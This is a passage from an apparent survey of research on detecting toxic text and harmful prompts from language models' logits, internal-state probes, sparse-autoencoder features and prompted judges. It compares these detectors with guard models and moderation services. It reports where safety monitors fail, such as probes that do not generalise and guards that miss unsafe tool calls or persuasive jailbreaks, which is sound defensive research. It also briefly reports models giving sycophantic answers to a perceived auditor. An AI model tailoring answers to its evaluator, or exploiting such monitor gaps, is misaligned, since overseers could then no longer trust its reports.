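score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

Training minimizes the same penalty used to train a probe, plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), where λ is 0.001. The extra term pushes most weights close to zero, so the score depends on relatively few tokens.

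The detector needs the logarithm to pick up changes in very small probabilities. Suppose a toxic prompt raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.00001 to 0.001. The model is still almost certain not to say "Sorry", and the probability has risen by less than a thousandth, but the log-odds have risen from −11.5 to −6.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, Hu and colleagues' detector caught 1% of toxic prompts when trained on plain probabilities and 81% when trained on log-odds.

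MULI uses a model's outputs, but it is close to a linear probe. The model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by a fixed matrix, so a weighted sum of logits is also a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. MULI therefore in effect probes the last layer at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal.

### How well MULI works

Hu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to train MULI on 5,082 ToxicChat prompts, then tested it on another 5,083. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation service and with an early version of Llama Guard, which Meta built from Llama 2 7B. They ran the same comparison on their own labelled selection from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the percentage of toxic prompts each method caught at two false positive rates.

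| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS, 1% | LMSYS, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2 | 42.5 | 88.7 | 66.9 |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 34.0 | 8.3 | 43.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard | 49.7 | 5.3 | 67.5 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 39.0 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 63.7 |

Low false positive rates matter because toxic prompts, like hateful tweets, are rare.

The 42.5% is less certain than it looks. The ToxicChat test set contains 4,721 harmless prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only four false alarms. The cut-off therefore depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and a couple of wrong labels could move it a long way. Results for different amounts of training data show this instability. MULI caught 33% of toxic prompts after training on 100 examples, 28% after 1,000 and 43% after all 5,082. At a false positive rate of 1%, which allows 47 false alarms,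 MULI still leads Llama Guard by a wide margin, and that result is much more reliable.

MULI also did better than GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 2. On ToxicChat, MULI caught 86.7% of toxic prompts and GPT-4o caught 71.8%, both at a false positive rate of 1.4%. On LMSYS, MULI caught 97.2% and GPT-4o caught 92.2%, both at a false positive rate of 6.1%. But GPT-4o's prompt asked whether the content was toxic without defining the word. A polite jailbreak is not toxic in the ordinary sense, so GPT-4o could have answered correctly and still been marked wrong. MULI had learned from thousands of examples what the dataset counted as toxic. The comparison shows that MULI is a good detector for this data, but not that Llama 2's logits contain knowledge missing from its answers.

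MULI's results after training on ten prompts, nine harmless and one toxic, are better evidence that the signal was already in the logits. This version caught 60.8% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1% and 13.8% at 0.1%, more than Llama Guard in both cases. One toxic example can indicate which logits to use, but it can hardly teach a classifier what toxicity is. In this version, the weight for "I" was among the largest 0.3%. After training on the full dataset, the largest weights included those for "Unable" and "Cannot", while "Sorry" had almost no weight.

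MULI performed worse when Hu and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the version trained on LMSYS caught 33.4% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, still far more than Llama Guard. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 31.3% in LMSYS, about half as many as OpenAI's moderation service. On a third dataset, used to train neither version, the two versions caught 24.9% and 25.9%, compared with about 15% for each of the two moderation tools.

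### What MULI detects

If MULI detects traces of refusal, it should work best with models that have been trained to refuse. Hu and colleagues built it on a range of models and compared the results with how often each model resisted jailbreaks in a standard test. MULI worked clearly better with the more resistant models. With Llama 2 7B, it caught 82% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 70% with Mistral 7B. But the models also differ in size, age and training data, so safety training may not be the only cause.

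The result for GPT-2 complicates this explanation. GPT-2 is a base model with no safety training, but MULI still caught 41% of toxic prompts using its logits, slightly more than OpenAI's moderation service did. A base model's predictions depend on a prompt's topic and wording, and a classifier trained on 5,082 labelled examples can learn which topics and wordings tend to be labelled toxic. Some of MULI's success with Llama 2 probably also comes from learning these associations.

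Hu and colleagues also scored all toxic prompts together, including those that Llama 2 refuses outright. Their scores therefore don't measure how well MULI catches the toxic prompts that the model answers, where it would help most. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, the model's internal states for harmful instructions it accepts resemble those for harmless ones. This suggests that such prompts are harder for MULI to detect, since it reads the model at that point.

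The errors also suggest that MULI is better at detecting what a model might refuse than at detecting abuse, which is a serious weakness for evaluating text. The harmless prompts with the highest scores included "Tell me something risque" and a request for flirtatious lines to send to a partner. One of the toxic prompts with the lowest scores asked for "Walter whites recipe", an allusion to the drug-making chemist in *Breaking Bad*. Another asked the model to compare the names in two biographies, one of which contained a disgusting claim about a professor. Comparing names is harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse, even though the biography is toxic.

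### Comparing a probe with the same model's answer

Testing whether a model's internal states show more than its answers requires comparing the two in the same model. Tillman and Mossing did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other categories. They asked the model whether each passage contained, for example, harassment, and subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". They used AUC to compare this score with several probes. AUC needs no cut-off, so a model that answers "Yes" too readily is not penalised if it ranks the passages correctly.

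Asking the model was hard to improve on when there were few labelled examples, but probes did better once there were enough, including on harassment, the category closest to toxic language. The most data-efficient method combined the two. Tillman and Mossing added the yes-or-no question after the passage and trained a probe on the vector at the last token, just before the model would have answered. The question apparently makes the model gather the relevant information at that token, where the probe can use it.

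Three other results suggest that the probes' advantage comes largely from the labels. Tillman and Mossing tested an older method that finds the main direction in which the vectors differ without using labels, and it did no better than asking the model. A classifier that combined a prompted probe's score with the model's answer was hardly better than the better of the two alone, so neither seems to contain much information that the other lacks. Including labelled examples in the prompt did not improve the model's answers and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence, so the model could not learn the experts' standard from examples in its prompt, as logistic regression could from its training examples.

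The comparison also probably underestimates how good the model's answers can be. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before answering, which many current models do. They mention that a much smaller model with specialized training matched or slightly beat their best method on harassment and violence.

Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps between internal states and behaviour, but for harmful requests. Their detector, Latent Guard, checks whether the vector at the end of an instruction is closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the version based on Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasive jailbreak prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness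 barely changed. However, refusing a request is different from judging it harmful, and a model that complies might still answer correctly if someone asked whether the request was harmful.

### Comparing internal states with guard models

Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are language models further trained to label text safe or unsafe. This training makes them a tougher comparison than an ordinary chatbot. Jiao and colleagues compared guard models with SIREN, a detector that reads the internal states of the general-purpose models the guards were built from. SIREN trains a linear probe at every layer, keeps the internal values that the probes weight most heavily, and gives more influence to layers whose probes did well. A small neural network then combines these values. The table gives macro-F1, in percent, on ToxicChat and averaged over seven datasets.

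| General-purpose model | SIREN, average | Guard, average | SIREN, ToxicChat | Guard, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 72.2 |

SIREN had a better average score than the guards with all four models, but the Qwen guards scored slightly higher on ToxicChat. SIREN was also trained on examples from all seven datasets, whereas Jiao and colleagues used the guards as their developers released them. Part of SIREN's lead may therefore come from learning each dataset's rules. The best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B scored about four points below the guard, so SIREN's lead there depended on what it adds to a single-layer probe.

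The same caution applies to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets for probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that simple classifiers can find the safety information there. But these probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one vector from that layer would have about 4,000. Their success shows that the layer contains the information, but it doesn't show that a simple classifier can find it.

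The clearest gap between internal states and verdicts comes from software agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a payment system. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) used pairs of records with identical messages and final actions. The records differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe record. They tested whether three guard models scored the unsafe record in each pair higher, and none did better than chance.

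Jiao and Anderson then examined the guards' internal states. At each layer, they subtracted the average last-token vector of the safe records from that of the unsafe ones, and used the resulting direction to rank pairs not used to calculate it. The ranking was correct for up to 94% of the pairs in the guards and 98% in the general-purpose models. When the missing information concerned a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance.

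This is strong evidence that a model's internal states can contain information that its verdict omits. It is less clear whether the models represent that information as a danger, since the direction might mark only that the called tool's description is incomplete. The guards had also learned mainly to recognize harmful content, which gave them little basis for reporting a faulty tool call. On pairs that did differ in harmful content, their verdicts were right more than 70% of the time. The directions for the two kinds of risk were almost perpendicular, so success with tool calls is weak evidence of success with insults.

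Jiao and Anderson also trained probes on six collections of agent records. Their linear probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7% macro-F1, compared with 62.3% for the best guard. When they tested each collection with a probe trained only on the other five, the average fell to 62.6%, barely above the best guard's 61.1%. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 58.3%.

In their fairest comparison, Jiao and Anderson trained the whole model to give verdicts, using the same data they used to train the probes. The retrained models beat the linear probes by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B. More elaborate probes that read several layers roughly matched or slightly beat the retrained models. With equal training data, most of the advantage of internal states disappeared. Training a probe still took only about a sixth of the time, and using one didn't require the model to write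 an answer.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors

A linear probe spreads its weights over thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a vector x, the features are

f = σ(Wx + c),

where W and c are learned and σ sets most of the values to zero. The network learns to rebuild x from the active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognizable property, such as the presence of an insult.

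The way researchers choose toxicity features affects what they can detect. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) fed a model profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, noted which features responded most strongly or most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving between three and eight per layer. This procedure is well suited to finding features for foul language, but it could easily miss one that responds to polite contempt.

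*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of the Qwen3 models, instead uses labelled texts and tests the features directly on toxic language. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active in toxic texts than in clean ones:

difference = p(active | toxic) − p(active | clean).

They kept between one and ten features with the largest differences and classified a new text as toxic if any of these features was active at any token. This rule has no learned weights, and anyone can trace a verdict to a particular feature and word.

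On a balanced set of 1,000 English texts, the rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. A single feature active in 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would nearly match this, with an F1 of about 0.89. Adding features catches more toxic texts but can also add false alarms, and using more than a very small number brought little benefit. Across 13 languages, choosing the features with only a tenth of the labelled texts preserved about 99% of the performance. The best layers for English were in the middle and later parts of the models, whereas Waldis and colleagues identified lower layers. The toxicity signal is evidently concentrated in a few features, although a feature that responds to swear words could also do well on this test.

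Sparse autoencoders don't seem to reveal much that ordinary probes miss. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the two on multilingual toxicity data, using three layers of the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Across those layers, classifiers scored 0.759, 0.794 and 0.766 with the autoencoder features, and 0.772, 0.792 and 0.765 with the original vectors. Tillman and Mossing found that features did better, but only when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens, which can preserve the signal from a brief insult in a long passage. Taking the maximum of each value in the original vectors made their probes worse, probably because those values have no clear meaning individually. With plenty of training data, ten features were enough for a competitive harassment detector.

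## The view that only some models can judge, and only some kinds of toxicity

A researcher who prompts a model for a verdict, or trains a probe on its vectors, assumes that the model has learned something about the kind of toxicity in question. Koh, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?* that researchers should check this first. Their method, LATTE (LLMs As ToxiciTy Evaluator), tests a model on each kind of toxicity and uses its verdicts only for the kinds where it passes. To pass, the model must be able to recognize that kind of toxicity, which they call awareness, and its own answers must not lean toward it, which they call neutrality. The case for testing awareness is strong, but the evidence that a lack of neutrality causes wrong verdicts is much weaker.

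### Three factors and their tests

Koh and colleagues divide toxicity into three factors. Demeaning content covers insults and profanity. Partiality covers text that takes sides against a group or on a contested issue. Ethical preference covers text that is neither demeaning nor partial but conflicts with a reader's moral values. They call this last kind of text "weak toxic".

Researchers tested models' awareness of demeaning content by having them read a text and choose between "Demeaning" and "Respectful". GPT-3.5 chose correctly 92.8% of the time and GPT-4 94.4%. Smaller models tended to do worse, and their results depended more on the wording of the prompt.

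The neutrality test for this factor is the Aggression Questionnaire, which psychologists use with people. It has 29 statements about physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility, each rated from 1 to 5, so totals run from 29 to 145. In a 1992 study, men averaged 77.8 and women 68.2. GPT-4 scored 77 and Llama2 70B scored 66, while GPT-3.5 scored 108, GPT-3 116 and Llama2 7B 135. Koh and colleagues accepted GPT-4 and Llama2 70B as judges.

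For partiality, the awareness test uses 1,100 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a dataset about stereotypes. In one, a Mormon and a Muslim both flee a place shortly before a bomb goes off, and the model must say who probably planted it. The right answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, Llama2 70B 79.6%, and Gemini Pro 60.7%, which was a failing score. The test measures whether a model avoids stereotypes in its own answers, but a model might do that without detecting a stereotype in someone else's writing.

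The neutrality test for partiality is the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama2 70B all scored as libertarian left. Koh and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell questions about demographic stereotypes from questions about contested political or social issues, and the models did this well. LATTE therefore uses them to judge demographic bias but not opinions on contested issues.

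No model passed the test of ethical preference, which involves choosing the best of several options according to duty, virtue or overall benefit. GPT-4 was right on 58% of the duty questions, 41% of the virtue questions and 73% of the benefit questions, compared with 64%, 82% and 64% for a small trained classifier. The failure is hard to interpret because people often disagree about the right answer. Koh and colleagues dropped ethical preference from a revised version of the paper.

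### Choosing the prompt

To find a good prompt, Koh and colleagues tried many combinations on 50 texts from each of two datasets. They wrote the instructions in plain English or as computer code, and asked for scores from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. They also tried adding a request to think step by step, a definition of toxicity, a description of its opposite, and the word "toxic" in Korean and Sanskrit. Formally, they looked for

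argmax P(y | x, M, s, c, i),

the combination of model M, format s, content c and scale i that makes the correct label y most probable for a text x. In practice, this meant running the combinations and keeping the most accurate.

The final prompt is in plain English and includes a definition, a scale from 0 to 1 and a request for step-by-step thinking. It also restricts the output to integers, so the only possible scores are 0 and 1. LATTE therefore labels texts as toxic or safe but doesn't measure how toxic they are.

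The definition made the biggest difference, probably because the two datasets use the word "toxic" so differently. In ParaDetox, it means profanity. One of its toxic texts praises a ham sandwich as "the good sh*t", and the safe version calls it "the good thing". Few readers would take offence at either, so a model can hardly label both correctly unless someone tells it that swearing counts. In Prosocial Dialogue, a collection of conversations, Koh and colleagues treat an utterance as toxic if the dataset marks it as needing caution, for instance because it is unethical, biased or antisocial. Supplying the dataset's definition improved detection for every model on both datasets, except for a later version of GPT-4, which did no better on Prosocial Dialogue.

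Changes to capitals, spacing and punctuation shifted GPT-4's accuracy by less than four percentage points. Paraphrasing the definition had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4's detection rate for toxic Prosocial Dialogue texts by about eight points. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, the paraphrase lowered that rate by less than one point. But the examples also made GPT-4 more likely to call texts toxic, which raised its false positive rate from about 12% to 21%.

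### How well the qualified models did

Koh and colleagues tested the two qualified models on 500 texts from each dataset, half of them toxic. They compared the models with Perspective and three trained classifiers, named here after their training data. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of toxic or safe texts that each detector labelled correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the toxic and safe percentages.

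| Detector | ParaDetox, toxic | ParaDetox, safe | Prosocial, toxic | Prosocial, safe | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (LATTE) | 85.6 | 96.0 | 58.8 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama2 70B (LATTE) | 97.2 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| ToxiGen | 89.6 | 87.2 | 32.8 | 93.6 | 75.8 | 67.8 |
| Perspective | 94.4 | 97.6 | 21.2 | 97.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| FairPrism | 65.6 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
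| HateSpeech | 4.0 | 97.6 | 22.0 | 97.6 | 55.3 | 21.4 |

GPT-4 scored 12 F1 points higher than the best of the trained detectors. But the lead comes entirely from Prosocial Dialogue, where the figures in the table imply an F1 of about 69% for GPT-4 and 34% for Perspective. On ParaDetox, Perspective scored about 96% and GPT-4 about 90%, so Perspective was better at detecting profanity than GPT-4 was with a definition in its prompt.

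Llama2 70B also had a higher F1 than any trained detector, but its balanced accuracy was below Perspective's because it labelled 56% of the clean ParaDetox sentences toxic. F1 ignores how many safe texts a detector gets right, so a detector that flags too much can still score well. Flagging every text would have given about the same F1 as Perspective and ToxiGen. Koh and colleagues recommend Llama2 70B for cautious assessments, but it would be a poor choice where false alarms matter.

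Individual texts from Prosocial Dialogue show more clearly what LATTE adds. The HateSpeech classifier missed "Of course she'll get the nomination over me. She's a minority." Perspective missed "I don't think handicapped people are athletes", although ToxiGen caught it. Only LATTE, this time with Llama3 70B as the judge, caught the text in which a speaker was struggling in a Spanish class and "ended up resorting to taking harder drugs to get by".

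The remark about athletes is contemptuous without being crude, and a good judge of toxicity should catch it. The remark about drugs insults nobody. A chatbot should respond to it with care, but Perspective's definition of toxicity doesn't cover it. Some of LATTE's advantage on Prosocial Dialogue therefore comes from applying a broader standard that the trained detectors were never given. This flexibility is useful, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 knows more about toxic language than the detectors do.

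LATTE's mistakes include some texts that nobody could judge fairly without more context. Koh and colleagues mention "It's a dream of mine", which the dataset pairs with a guideline against throwing a meat barbecue next to PETA, the animal rights group. Others involve politics, such as a plain statement that Hillary ran for president and lost.

### Does an aggressive model make a worse judge?

Koh and colleagues justify the neutrality tests partly by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The two models had similar awareness of demeaning content, but GPT-3.5 scored 61.2% on ParaDetox, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 had also given much more aggressive answers to the questionnaire, they conclude that neutrality affects how well a model judges.

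Comparing two models can't establish this, since GPT-4 is newer and more capable in many ways. It may just be better at applying an odd definition, such as one that makes a compliment to a sandwich toxic. The same paper gives results for five other models, which allow a better test. In this table, ParaDetox accuracy is the average of the accuracies on toxic and safe texts. GPT-4's 90.8% is calculated this way, and GPT-3.5's figure is assumed to be.

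| Model | Aggression score | ParaDetox accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 70B | 66 | 70.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 67 | 85.2 |
| Llama3 70B | 69 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 77 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 108 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, aggression and accuracy have a correlation of −0.55, which fits the argument. Without GPT-3.5 the correlation is +0.27, so the apparent link depends on that one model. Llama2 70B, the least aggressive model, was also the second-worst judge. Koh and colleagues suggest that safety training explains its mild answers. The same training may have made it too quick to call clean sentences toxic, in which case a low aggression score could be a sign that a model will wrongly flag clean text.

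### The contentious questions

The other argument for neutrality concerns politics. Koh and colleagues used SQuARe, a Korean dataset of sensitive questions, to test GPT-4 on one-sided answers to contentious ones, such as whether the country should raise a property tax or develop nuclear weapons. They told GPT-4 that an answer might be toxic if committing to one side could cause harm, for example by suppressing minority opinions. It scored 18.0%, far below the 50% they give for random guessing. They connect this failure with GPT-4's libertarian-left leaning.

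A score so far below chance suggests that GPT-4 consistently disagreed with the labels, but the reason may not be political. One of the answers is a polite statement that a higher tax is needed to stop property speculation. Most people would call that an opinion, and GPT-4 apparently did too. If all the answers in the test are labeled "unacceptable", as the description suggests, then 18.0% is just the share that GPT-4 called toxic.

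A politically biased GPT-4 should also have excused left-wing answers and flagged right-wing ones, but a single overall score can't show whether it did. Llama2 70B leans the same way on the political compass but scored 43.8%, so political leaning alone doesn't determine the score. Koh and colleagues describe a case that fits their explanation badly. When asked whether companies should develop ordering machines that elderly people can use easily, the model said yes. It then gave the label "not toxic" to an answer that called such machines unnecessary. A neutral judge should tolerate an opinion it disagrees with, as the model did here, but Koh and colleagues see the two responses as inconsistent.

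LATTE may still be right to avoid contested issues, because a model can also be unreliable about politics if it associates the whole subject with toxicity, whichever side a text is on. When Wang and colleagues looked for topics that models associate with toxicity, political themes were most strongly associated with false alarms, and GPT-4 Turbo's associations were sharper than those of less advanced models.

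### Can a questionnaire measure a model's leaning?

Both neutrality tests assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire predict what it will do elsewhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked this for 17 models with established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It compared the sexism answers with the stereotyped language in reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and the racism answers with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users.

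The questionnaire scores did not predict the models' behaviour, although the questionnaires had looked sound at first because models with more sexist answers also tended to give more racist ones, as people do. For sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more biased way. Many answers also depended on the layout of the test. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

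Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The Aggression Questionnaire is similarly direct, so it may have the same weakness, though they did not test it. In LATTE's version, the questionnaire prompt also tells the model to speak like a person with personal beliefs, whereas the judging prompt tells it that it is "a specialized toxicity scoring machine", so the test measures a character that the model isn't supposed to play when it judges.

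Models' scores on political tests depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the political compass test to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default. When the prompt said the question came from a conservative Republican, five moved to the right of centre. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to 0.47. Saying the question came from a progressive Democrat changed the scores much less, apparently because the models already expected someone like that. When asked who was probably asking such questions, they usually described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

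The default leaning appears in model after model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, reports that larger models lean more towards the libertarian left than smaller ones, and that the leaning is strongest in English. A strict version of LATTE's political test would therefore disqualify most current models, and the larger ones most clearly. But if one sentence about the asker can reverse the result, the test can't show which leaning, if any, a model has when prompted to moderate a comment.

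### Changing a judge's leaning

A better test of whether a model's leanings affect its verdicts is to change only the leaning. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. They further trained copies on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, after removing posts that looked hateful. They then trained every copy on the same labelled hate speech. Koh and colleagues cite this as evidence that a model's biases carry over into its judgements.

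The effect was small, with every copy's overall balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning copies scored 89.8 and 89.9, and the two right-leaning ones 88.0 and 88.8. The right-leaning copies did slightly better on hate speech against white people. Right-leaning copies had both the best and the worst scores on hate speech against men, so the pattern doesn't hold for every group. Each copy had also been trained on more than 76,000 labelled examples, which probably removed much of the difference between them. A prompted judge has no such training, so its leanings could matter more.

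Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested prompted judges by giving them personas, short descriptions of a character to adopt. They had each model take the political compass test as some 200,000 characters, chose several hundred of the most extreme, and had the model classify hate speech as each one. On 10,000 general texts, the personas changed the average accuracy of the three text-only models by little more than one point, but they did change how readily the models flagged texts as hateful. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 36.7% of the texts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones.

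The differences were much larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all 688 posts hateful. The table gives the percentage that two models flagged when given left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Target of the post | Llama-3.1-8B, left | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-70B, left | Llama-3.1-70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
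| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more posts regardless of their target. The larger model and Qwen2.5-32B were more protective of their persona's own side. LATTE's political argument depends on this kind of directional bias, which an overall accuracy score on general hate speech would not show.

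Civelli and colleagues' result is still not evidence about a model's default leaning, because they chose extreme characters, and a capable model told to play a partisan should judge like one. Personas can also change verdicts in ways that have little to do with the trait they describe. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) assigned personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave different verdicts on 63% of the posts under two personas that differed in only one of the four traits. In a survey of 293 people, those whose type included "feeling" tended to label more posts as hate speech, but in the models, "thinking" personas raised confidence that a post was hateful.

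Researchers who worry about a model judge's politics can compare its error rates on abuse aimed at opposing groups instead of giving it a questionnaire. Models can differ greatly in such direct tests. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested four model judges on whether responses to stereotype-probing prompts were biased, first with clean text and then with errors added. The errors made the judges more likely to call the responses biased, and the most stable judge was about ten times as stable as the least stable.

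## The view that the apparent knowledge is mostly surface cues

Sceptics accept that detectors label most toxic texts correctly, but doubt that this requires any knowledge of toxicity. Toxic texts contain many swear words, harmful requests follow a few stock phrasings, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn such patterns even if the model knows nothing about toxicity. This argument is strongest against trained probes and weaker against models that are simply asked whether a text is toxic, although those models also miss much of the hostility in politely worded texts.

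### Did the probe learn the task from its labels?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its labels. A control task has the same form as the real task but random answers. The model can't have learned these answers in training, so a probe that does well must have memorized them.

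Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could memorize almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

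Toxicity labels apply to whole texts, so the control task needs adapting. Its random labels have to depend on something that recurs across texts. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each word in the vocabulary and label every text by the result for its first word. If each text got a separate random label instead, no probe could predict the labels of new texts, and every probe would look selective. Suppose a large probe gets 92% of the real labels right and 86% of the random ones. Its selectivity is 6 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A smaller probe that scores 90% and 60% has a selectivity of 30 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

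The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, and researchers now design controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from partway through a model's reasoning is enough to recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

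An older check runs the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, so a probe can succeed on its vectors only by using the words of the text and the labels. If the model gained any knowledge in training, the probe must do better on the trained model's vectors than on the copy's.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that accuracy on the control task also depends on the model, since vectors that make words easy to identify also make random labels easy to memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to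 transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure penalizes a probe that needs many examples.

For toxicity, the larger problem is that selectivity rules out only memorization. A probe that found only a direction for swear words could pass a selectivity test, because that direction exists in the model's vectors and helps little in predicting random labels.

The labels can't account for all of the probes' success, however. Prompted models need no labelled examples, and MULI caught 61% of toxic prompts after training on ten. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tests this more directly by changing the model while keeping the labels and probes the same. It compares two models of about a billion parameters, only one of which was trained on extra toxic text. Probes trained on 8,960 texts from ToxiGen were more accurate on average for that model (p = 0.0002). If the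 probes had learned everything from the labels, the model's training data would have made no difference. The gap in accuracy is unlikely to be chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how large it is.

### False Sense of Security

The best-known criticism of probes is about wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from seven collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTailsEval. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and from two collections of factual questions. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes took the last token's vector at the last layer as input.

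When the training and test requests came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, and tested them on collections not used in training. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, when the harmful training collection was BeaverTailsEval.

| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
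|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

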